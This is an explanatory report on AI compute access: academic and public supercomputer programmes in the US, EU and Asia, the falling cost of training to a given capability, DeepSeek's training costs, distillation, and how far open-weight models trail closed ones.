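These figures don't show that having more GPUs caused the citations, because well-known groups have both more GPUs and more readers. When Chen and colleagues controlled for authors' earlier citations and their institutions' prominence, the gain in rank fell only from 3.1 to 2.7 points among papers with enough data. Advantages they could not measure may explain some of the remaining gain.

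### How all these findings can be true

The studies that find academics losing ground mostly count large models or follow topics that use a lot of compute, while those that find a weak effect look at researchers' ordinary projects, most of which need no large model. A university can therefore disappear from a list of the largest models and keep publishing influential papers.

Researchers also choose questions that suit their hardware. One respondent to the CSET survey said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". If a laboratory has ten good ideas and two of them need a thousand GPUs, it drops those two and publishes the other eight, which may earn as many citations as any company's papers. A study of published work would find that the laboratory's small cluster did no harm, because the data wouldn't include the two papers it never wrote.

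Ranking papers within a topic further hides the effect of a chip shortage. Chen and colleagues found the most powerful hardware in work on AI agents, programming models and language modelling, and much less in work on syntax and sentiment. If a shortage pushes a researcher from language modelling to syntax, the ranking compares the resulting paper only with others on syntax. That comparison is fair to the paper, but it doesn't show that the researcher changed topics because of the shortage.

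Much of the hardware also goes unreported. Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues surveyed authors and could compare their answers with their papers in 140 cases. In 46% of these, the authors had used more GPUs than they reported, often for experiments they left out of the paper. Even a complete description of the hardware doesn't give the compute used, because it doesn't include how long the GPUs ran. Errors like these usually make a real link look weaker than it is.

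Researchers who query a company's model over the internet or download an open-weight model may report using no GPUs, although their results depend on a model that took thousands of chips to train. Their papers can make large-scale compute look unnecessary when someone else has paid for it.

The evidence suggests that academics still do influential work despite scarce compute, but that the scarcity has largely stopped them from building large models and running experiments that need a lot of compute. Citation counts can't measure how much the field loses as a result, because they don't cover research that was never done.

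### Which research needs large runs

Experiments on pretraining need the most compute. In the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, pretraining was the only stage of development that used significantly more GPUs than the others, and only 13% of the papers dealt with it. To compare two ways of pretraining, a researcher has to train at least two models that are otherwise alike, often at several sizes. DeepMind trained more than 400 models for its scaling-law study, and Chinchilla, the model it trained as the final test, used about 21 times as much compute as eight H100s can supply in 100 days.

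A small experiment can also give the wrong answer for a large model. For example, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes through a fixed collection of text falls as models grow, so a group that could train only small models would recommend too many passes for large ones.

When few people can repeat an experiment, a flawed explanation of its results can go uncorrected for years. Researchers first credited the success of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with text, to its training objective, which rewards the model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that controlled experiments, which took about three years to appear, showed that the objective mattered less than researchers had thought. They argue that the field meanwhile concentrated on one approach too early.

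Most other research needs far less compute. Theoretical work may need no GPUs, and researchers can often develop a new test or dataset with a few. Fine-tuning takes little compute because it uses little text. For example, training a model with 15 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 9×10^18 FLOP, or about 47 minutes on eight H100s at 40% utilisation. Specialised models such as AlphaFold and models for languages with little text can also take little compute.

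These are also the more promising areas for a small company. A start-up that spends $1 million on a general chatbot competes with developers that spend hundreds of times as much on a single training run. It could instead use the money to train or fine-tune many models for a narrow task, where its data or knowledge of the customers may matter more than model size.

### Who can check the leading models

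Independent scrutiny is the strongest reason to care whether academics have enough compute, because a company has less incentive to publish its own product's faults. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and estimated that academic-only teams published their code 81% of the time and industry-only teams 49% of the time. The sample is small, but the difference fits companies' interest in protecting their methods. They also mention a well-known paper on the risks of large language models, over which Google reportedly dismissed an employee who had helped write it.

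How much computing power researchers need to examine a model depends on what they want to learn. Testing how it behaves requires only access to the model and money for queries, because the model runs on the developer's chips. The main obstacle to such testing is usually getting the developer's permission.

Studying what happens inside a model requires access to its parameters and enough memory to hold them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and a typical academic project has four A100s, with at most 320. Researchers without a larger machine have to compress the model, run it very slowly from ordinary memory, or study a smaller one.

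Finding out why a model behaves as it does can take much more computing power. The most direct way to test whether certain training documents caused a fault, for example, is to retrain the model without them. Outsiders can't do this for Grok 4, so they have to experiment on smaller models and hope the result carries over, or persuade the developer to run the test.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend "structured access", in which a company lets approved researchers examine a model under controlled conditions without releasing it. OpenAI ran such a programme for GPT-3. They also recommend that outside auditors check developers' safety claims. Both measures would help with closed models more directly than new university clusters would. But both leave important decisions to negotiation, such as who qualifies and how to prevent misuse. A company that chooses its own examiners may also avoid its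 harshest critics.

Donated computing power has a similar weakness, because a researcher who relies on it may hesitate to criticise the company that can withdraw it. Shu and colleagues describe a Google programme that gives academics free time on more than 1,000 TPUs, and a cluster of 40,000 Trainium chips that Amazon announced in late 2024 for university researchers and others. A laboratory with four GPUs still gains a great deal from either, and Google requires participants to share their findings openly.

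## How much computing power do governments provide?

Governments and universities owned about 60% of the known computing power in AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Public programmes still give thousands of researchers and small companies free time on advanced chips, but most of these users run small or medium-sized projects. No public machine of known size that is now running could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in three months.

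### The shift to private ownership

The ownership figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). They searched the web, company announcements and existing rankings for large clusters of AI chips, then checked each one by hand. They included a cluster if it was on one campus and at least 1% as fast as the fastest cluster at the time. They classed a cluster as public if a government or university owned it, and as mixed if it had both public and private owners or if a government paid for more than a quarter of a private project.

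The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. It probably includes a much larger share of public machines, because governments publish details that companies keep secret. If it included every public machine, the true public share in 2025 would be 15% of that 10–20%, or 1.5–3%.

From 2019 to early 2025, the fastest company-owned computers became 2.7 times faster each year, while the fastest public ones became 1.9 times faster. The largest known public machine in March 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It cost about $600 million and had 22% of the speed of xAI's Colossus, which cost about $7 billion. Governments also build only a few such machines, mostly for science, while a large technology company may build dozens to serve its customers.

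### The United States

In January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which a federal task force was planning when Lohn and Musser wrote. Government agencies and companies supply its resources. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners.

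The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent (GovExec, 2026). In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money pays for coordination and support, not for hardware or research, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The task force had proposed a far larger scheme, costing $2.6 billion over six years (Stanford HAI, *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*).

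NSF pays for hardware separately, and some of its purchases are small. *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities* (Bruch, 2024) describes the addition of 136 H100s to a supercomputer in San Diego. At 40% utilisation, those chips could repeat GPT-3's training in about 68 days. Horizon, in Texas, is to be the country's biggest academic supercomputer. Its design includes about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s.

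Researchers apply for time on many of these machines through ACCESS, a $52 million NSF programme launched in 2022 (Dillon, 2022, *Continuing the Mission to Democratize 'ACCESS' to Cyberinfrastructure*). ACCESS approves small requests quickly and sends large ones to reviewers. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current award ends in 2027 (Allen and Taufer).

The Department of Energy has more money and larger machines. Its Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, aims to speed up science with AI. A $293 million call for proposals opened in March 2026. The mission received more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). About 6% succeeded, based on the first-year total of 297 projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

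Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission. The whole sum would pay for 100,000 H100 chips for a year at $2.74 an hour each. The pledge probably provides much less computing power than that, because part of it is software and companies may value their credits at list prices.

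The mission's first supercomputer, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, plans two more at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's next generation of chips (NNSA, 2026). The largest project is Solstice, which the department announced in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It is to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s.

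### Europe's AI factories

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body it runs with 38 participating countries and private members. EuroHPC's *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists 30,324 GPUs in operation in January 2026 and another 27,104 on the way. Most of the GPUs in operation are older chips with about a third of an H100's speed, so the group is equivalent to perhaps 13,500 H100s. The new ones are roughly equal to H100s, which would bring the total to about 40,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

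EuroHPC has chosen 19 sites as "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with training, data and technical help. Another 13 sites, called "antennas", offer this help locally and use a factory's supercomputer remotely. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the factories' supercomputers, according to the Council of the EU.

Small AI companies pay nothing for time used on innovation. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* describes this as a subsidy in kind, because companies get time on public machines and not credits to spend with a cloud provider. The application routes appear in EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) and on the website of LUMI, the supercomputer in Finland:

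| Route | Intended users | Allocation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | Small | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Experienced companies | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with bigger projects | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Several deadlines |
| AI and data-intensive | Scientists | Fixed, for a year | 1 month's review |
| Regular | Large scientific projects | For a year | 4 months' review |
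| Extreme Scale | The largest scientific projects | For a year | 6 months' review |

On H100s, 50,000 GPU-hours would be worth $137,000 at the October 2026 rental price. At 40% utilisation, they could train a model with 24 billion parameters on nearly 500 billion tokens. That is a substantial amount of computing power for a start-up to receive free after a four-day wait.

### The planned gigafactories

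The EU also wants up to seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, about four times as many as the largest AI factories will have. The plan combines up to €10 billion of public money with €20 billion of private investment. Each site should cost €4–5 billion.

Companies, not governments, will build the EU's AI gigafactories, but the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once the machines run. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its post-2027 budget.

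The call opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived and that the deadline would move to 3 December. This was weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders still had three weeks and tend to submit late. EuroHPC has since moved the deadline for one of the call's two parts to 4 February 2027 so that member states can finish their budgets, according to EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026) had planned to choose winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months, so the first could open in the second half of 2028 if the delay doesn't grow.

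The computing power that €30 billion buys depends on when the builders order chips. At the present cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, each site's share would pay for about 130 megawatts, enough to run roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each site instead has 100,000 chips as fast as today's Blackwells, it would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The seven sites together would then have as much computing power as OpenAI was using three years before they open.

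### Britain, India, Japan and South Korea

Britain's largest public AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and cost £225 million. The government promised that year to expand its public AI computing 20-fold by 2030. Twenty machines of that size would have the equivalent of about 109,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 6% of OpenAI's total for the end of 2025.

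India subsidises the use of about 38,000 chips of various types, which companies own. Users pay less than a dollar an hour on average. In 2025 the government gave one start-up, Sarvam, the use of 4,096 H100s for six months to build a model for Indian languages. At 40% utilisation, that was enough for 2.5×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's training is estimated to have used.

Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s, which researchers and companies can rent. South Korea has concentrated its support more than India has. In August 2025 it chose five teams to compete for government chips and build a national model, with teams eliminated at regular intervals. It also announced plans to get 50,000 of Nvidia's latest chips for public use.

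### Could a public machine train a leading model?

The next table compares machines by their speed on 16-bit numbers. It assumes that a single training run uses a whole machine for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Share of Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,400 | 3% |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 6,100 | 4% |
| Frontier (Oak Ridge, US) | 14,600 | 9% |
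| JUPITER (Germany) | about 24,000 | 15% |
| India's subsidised chips | at most about 38,000 | 23% |
| El Capitan (US) | 44,000 | 27% |
| One EU gigafactory (planned) | 100,000–250,000 | 62–154% |
| Solstice (US, planned) | about 250,000 | 154% |

Frontier, JUPITER and El Capitan could each train a model with more compute than GPT-4 used. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take El Capitan about 11 months and Frontier nearly three years. India's chips are of several types and spread across several data centres, so a single training run could not easily use them all.

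Developing a model like Grok 4, including experiments in the proportions Denain and Wu found, would occupy El Capitan for four to nine and a half years. The laboratory bought the machine mainly to simulate nuclear weapons and is unlikely to stop using it for that.

Once they open, Solstice and the gigafactories could train a model on Grok 4's scale. But if the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about 6×10^28 FLOP in mid-2028, at least 80 times what one gigafactory could do in 90 days. Even if growth slows to threefold a year, the largest run would need 17 times one gigafactory's 90-day capacity.

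Public supercomputers can still produce useful general models. In September 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which they trained on 15 trillion tokens at the national supercomputing centre. By the rule of 6, the training took 6.3×10^24 FLOP, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 but about an eightieth of Grok 4's total.

### Who gets the time

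Most time on American national systems goes to universities that already do a lot of research. Allen and Taufer report that "R1" universities, the top category in the standard American classification, had about 71% of the users from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Offering free time nationally has therefore not spread its use evenly. The figures don't prove that reviewers favour R1 universities, because these universities also employ many of the country's researchers.

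Applying takes staff as well as ideas. The first deadline for the Genesis call came about six weeks after it opened, and applicants might have to negotiate complicated agreements with partners. A university with a grants office and existing partnerships can manage both much more easily than a professor with a heavy teaching load. Universities led 168 of the first 278 projects selected, and national laboratories led 87, according to TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐* (2026).

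In Europe, EuroHPC had awarded 145 million node-hours (a node is one server) to 2,334 projects by January 2026. The average project received about 62,000 node-hours, enough to run one server for seven years. This is far more than a typical academic can get from a university cluster.

### Large machines or smaller grants?

Supporters of large public machines argue that a hundred departments with eight chips each still can't run big pretraining experiments. Large machines also tend to cost less for the same computing power. El Capitan cost $600 million. At $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, that money would have bought 2,400 servers with 19,200 chips, which together have less than half of El Capitan's computing power. The comparison is rough, because the prices date from different years and governments often get discounts on large orders.

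In a report quoted by McNeil (2026) in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, the European Commission also warns that relying on foreign clouds exposes data to other governments and puts services at risk. Gigafactories would only partly reduce that dependence. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that the chips will still be American, so the US government could restrict later shipments. The tender also lets American cloud companies be major customers and exempts some of their services from the sovereignty conditions. Open Future sees this as a sign that European demand may be too low to fill the sites.

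The case for smaller awards is that most research needs only a few chips. Allen and Taufer worry that large national programmes will draw money and staff away from unusual or exploratory work. NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady. The share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A programme for early-career computer scientists at less well-funded universities is now inactive. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that the mission's head, Darío Gil, rejects claims that his office is diverting research money to the mission.

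Cloud credits let a researcher use many chips for a week without anyone building a data centre, and choose newer chips the next year. But renting costs more in the long run, and donated credits make researchers depend on the donor.

The evidence favours smaller awards for most users and a few large machines for the experiments that need them. The case for building a public machine to rival the leading developers is much weaker, because even the planned public machines will probably be too small.

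### How quickly the hardware ages

Another objection to large machines is that they lose much of their value before researchers can make full use of them. The speed that a dollar buys has been growing 49% a year. Measured by what it would cost to replace, a year of a machine's computing time is therefore worth

1 / 1.49^(*n* − 1)

of its first year's value in year *n*. Over a five-year life, the first year accounts for 38% of the total value and the last for 8%. If a machine stands idle for its first year while users learn to program it, the public loses more than a third of its value and not a fifth.

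A machine also falls behind the leaders. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times faster each year. At that rate, a machine that is the world's fastest today would have about 1% of the leader's speed in five years, and would soon no longer meet their definition of an AI supercomputer. In March 2025, Colossus was 57 times as fast as Oak Ridge's Summit, which led in 2019.

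This is a strong reason to hire support staff before the chips arrive, but a weaker reason not to buy them. Old chips keep their value when new ones are scarce, as rising H100 rental prices showed in early 2026. Many scientific projects also don't need the newest hardware. The University of Illinois, for example, ran its Blue Waters supercomputer from 2013 to 2021, according to Shu and colleagues.

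The gigafactories are more exposed to their chips becoming outdated, because governments will commit to buying time on them for about five years. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's guidance, published before the call, allows companies to build in phases, so they could buy newer chips for the later phases.

### Have governments followed the 2022 advice?

Lohn and Musser advised the US government to teach researchers to use computing power efficiently, rather than rely on computing power alone. The NAIRR operations centre fits that advice closely. It will run a single portal, train users and answer their questions. NSF will also link it to programmes that prepare scientific datasets and help regions share computers and train staff. Europe's AI factories also offer training and technical support, which is the main purpose of the antennas.

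Lohn and Musser also doubted that NAIRR could match the large research centres in computing power, and they were right. Governments have since moved towards much bigger machines with the Genesis Mission and the gigafactories, betting that scale matters more than Lohn and Musser thought in 2022.

There may still be too little support. The operations centre's $35 million comes to $7 million a year. If all of that went on staff costing $200,000 a year each, it would pay for 35 people, or one for every 26 of the teams and educators that the pilot reached.

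## How soon can others match a leading model for less?

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls every year. By a mid-range estimate, a capability that costs $100 million in computing to train today will cost about $1 million in three years. Well-funded rivals catch up much sooner. In December 2026, the best model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. A start-up with $1 million to spend on training would need several years to catch up.

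### How the savings multiply

Better algorithms and better data reduce the number of FLOP a developer needs for a given result, and better chips reduce the price of each one. Suppose the FLOP needed fall by a factor of *a* each year, and the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of *h*. After *t* years,

cost = original cost / (*a* × *h*)^*t*

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 3 for *a* and 1.3 for *h*. At those rates, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $1.7 million in three years. If *h* is instead 1.49, to match the 49% a year that Epoch AI has measured for chips since 2023, it would cost $1.1 million. Most of that fall comes from algorithms, which alone would cut the cost to $3.7 million, compared with $30 million from better chips alone.

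A newcomer's model can also learn from existing models. If that cut the compute needed to a quarter, the cost in the example would be $280,000. But some measured rates of algorithmic progress are based partly on models that learned from other models, so applying both reductions can count the same saving twice.

### Measuring better algorithms

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, amounts of training text and scores at predicting text. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. A newer model therefore performs like an older model that was larger and trained on more text.

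Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so improvements in how efficiently models use each one multiply. If better methods doubled both the effective number of parameters and the effective number of tokens every 17 months, effective compute would double every eight and a half months. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell nearly threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

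The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this clearly false and warns that it could make the estimated rate too high or too low. A simpler method is to choose a test score and plot how much compute successive models needed to reach it. With few models, this can give ridiculous results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. Extending that monthly rate over a year would imply a 244-million-fold saving.

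Newer studies use broader measures of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, plots the models that set a new low for compute at each level of ability. The last column applies each rate, together with the 49% for chips, to the $100 million example:

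| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | $1.1 million |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | $700,000 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | $140,000 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | $30,000 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | $7,400 |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | $140 |

The bottom row can't be right as a three-year forecast, because $140 rents one H100 for about two days. Even the middle rows are very uncertain. Epoch AI's guess is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and the model families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* range from 1 to 50. A direct comparison of two OpenAI models favours the lower rates. The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, an exam-style test, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

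### Gains that appear only at large scale

A threefold yearly gain compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They changed a small transformer one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the modern design with the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements gained only 7.9-fold. Even with other papers' estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts, the total gain was below 100-fold.

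Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Replacing Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law with Chinchilla's cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else cut it by a factor of 2.6. Together these changes account for an efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. Most of that gain came from the new architecture and the new scaling law, which both save more at larger scale.

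By their extrapolation, the advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, or roughly in proportion to compute to the power 0.35. A developer with a thousandth of the compute therefore gets about an eleventh of the advantage. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of new algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

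Transformers greatly reduced the computing power needed to match a large LSTM, but GPT-4 was already a transformer, so a rival trying to match it with less computing power needs methods that improve on GPT-4's. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one such method, mixture-of-experts, gives a constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer. A rate of progress measured from 2012 includes the earlier gain from switching to transformers, so it can make catching up with a current model look easier than it is.

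The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, none of which used more than about 10^18 FLOP. It also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Small developers can use much of that data, including filtered web datasets that anyone can download. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because compute was growing. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found more methods that work at small scale.

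### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Cheaper training helps rich developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the most money reach levels nobody has reached before. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Many more people could then afford such a classifier, but a company with $1,000 could also afford a better one.

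The model of Pilz and colleagues has three kinds of developer, which reach a new capability one after another in order of budget. Their wait depends on the ratio of the budgets:

years behind = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(*a* × *h*)

If *a* is 3, *h* is 1.49 and the leader spends $1 billion on a run, a company with $10 million reaches the same level 3.1 years later, and a laboratory with $100,000 reaches it after 6.2 years. The leader keeps improving in the meantime, so if all three budgets stay the same, the number of developers with any given capability keeps rising but nobody gets closer to the leader.

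Leaders have raised their budgets. Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. If the leader's spending grows at that rate, each year of growth adds ten months to the wait of a rival whose budget stays the same. With the older estimate of 2.4-fold, each year adds seven months. Matching Grok 4 on a budget of $1 million would take 4.6 years from when training it would cost $960 million, or 2.5 years if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

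Secrecy can lengthen the time others need to match a leading model. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that smaller developers will catch up more slowly if leaders keep their discoveries secret, but will still make progress as long as some knowledge spreads.

A ceiling on useful performance has the opposite effect. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer has little left to gain there. Many business tasks may reach such a ceiling too. But in trading or litigation, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot because the aim is to beat an opponent.

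### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, seemed to show that high performance no longer depended on heavy spending. Its technical report put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chip-hours are believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the rule of 6. To do this in the reported chip-hours, each chip would have had to average about 330 teraFLOP/s, a third of its 16-bit peak.

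The figure covers pretraining, an extension to longer texts and a small amount of post-training. It leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek said, earlier research and experiments. It also treats the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them only for the hours it used them for this training. Buying the 2,048 chips in the cluster would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. The final runs that Denain and Wu studied took 9.6% to 22.6% of their developers' research compute. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share, the computing for the whole effort cost $25 million to $58 million.

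In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. The company later said that training R1 cost $294,000, but this covers only the work done on top of V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total training compute at 4×10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's o1 at a speculative 4×10^25. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, so a company with much less compute caught up quickly. But it already had a strong base model, a skilled research team and thousands of chips.

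### Building on someone else's model

The cheapest way to get a capable model for a particular job is to fine-tune an existing one. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and typically needs about 16 bytes of memory for each, because the computer stores the parameter, its latest adjustment and running averages of earlier ones. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, the combined memory of 14 H100 GPUs.

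A popular fine-tuning shortcut called LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additions to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of parameters, or 16.8 million in total, LoRA might add two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, with 131,000 parameters between them. Training then needs little more memory than the model itself. Fine-tuning works well for teaching a format, a style or a narrow task, but it can't cheaply supply broad abilities that the original model lacks.

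Distillation transfers abilities from a strong model, the teacher, to another, the student. In the original method, the student learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so they train the student on that instead. Most people now call this distillation too.

DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The results, which Epoch AI collected, show how much the student's size matters. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions:

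| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation is cheap for someone who already has a good teacher model and a good student model. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them takes 7.7×10^20 FLOP by the rule of 6, or about $1,500 of H100 time. But Alibaba had already trained the student on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would cost about $6.7 million at the same prices.

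The savings are also smaller than these tests suggest. The distilled models needed far less pretraining compute to reach a given score in mathematics, but only several times less on GPQA. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, probably less than ten. Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and a developer that wants a strong reasoning model still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

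Leading developers object to rivals training on their models' outputs, known as distillation, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, according to Epoch AI. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, those would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of the company's yearly spending on research compute. The developers complain that a rival gets the benefit of expensive research for the price of the queries. Critics can reply that these developers trained on other people's writing without permission, although those writers had no contract with the developers, while customers do. A developer can protect itself by offering its best model only to selected customers, but this loses sales.

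### How far open-weight models trail

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first closed model on public sale that had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

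Most other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Some measures show a longer lag in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in that field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for earlier models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

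Defenders against cyberattacks can use this delay to prepare before attackers get the same abilities without a company's safeguards, but it may be short. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

These lags depend heavily on how people measure them. Raschka compares models on public sale, so the true gap could be longer if the leaders have better models they haven't released. A lag also grows daily until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November. *How far behind are open models?* found lags of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

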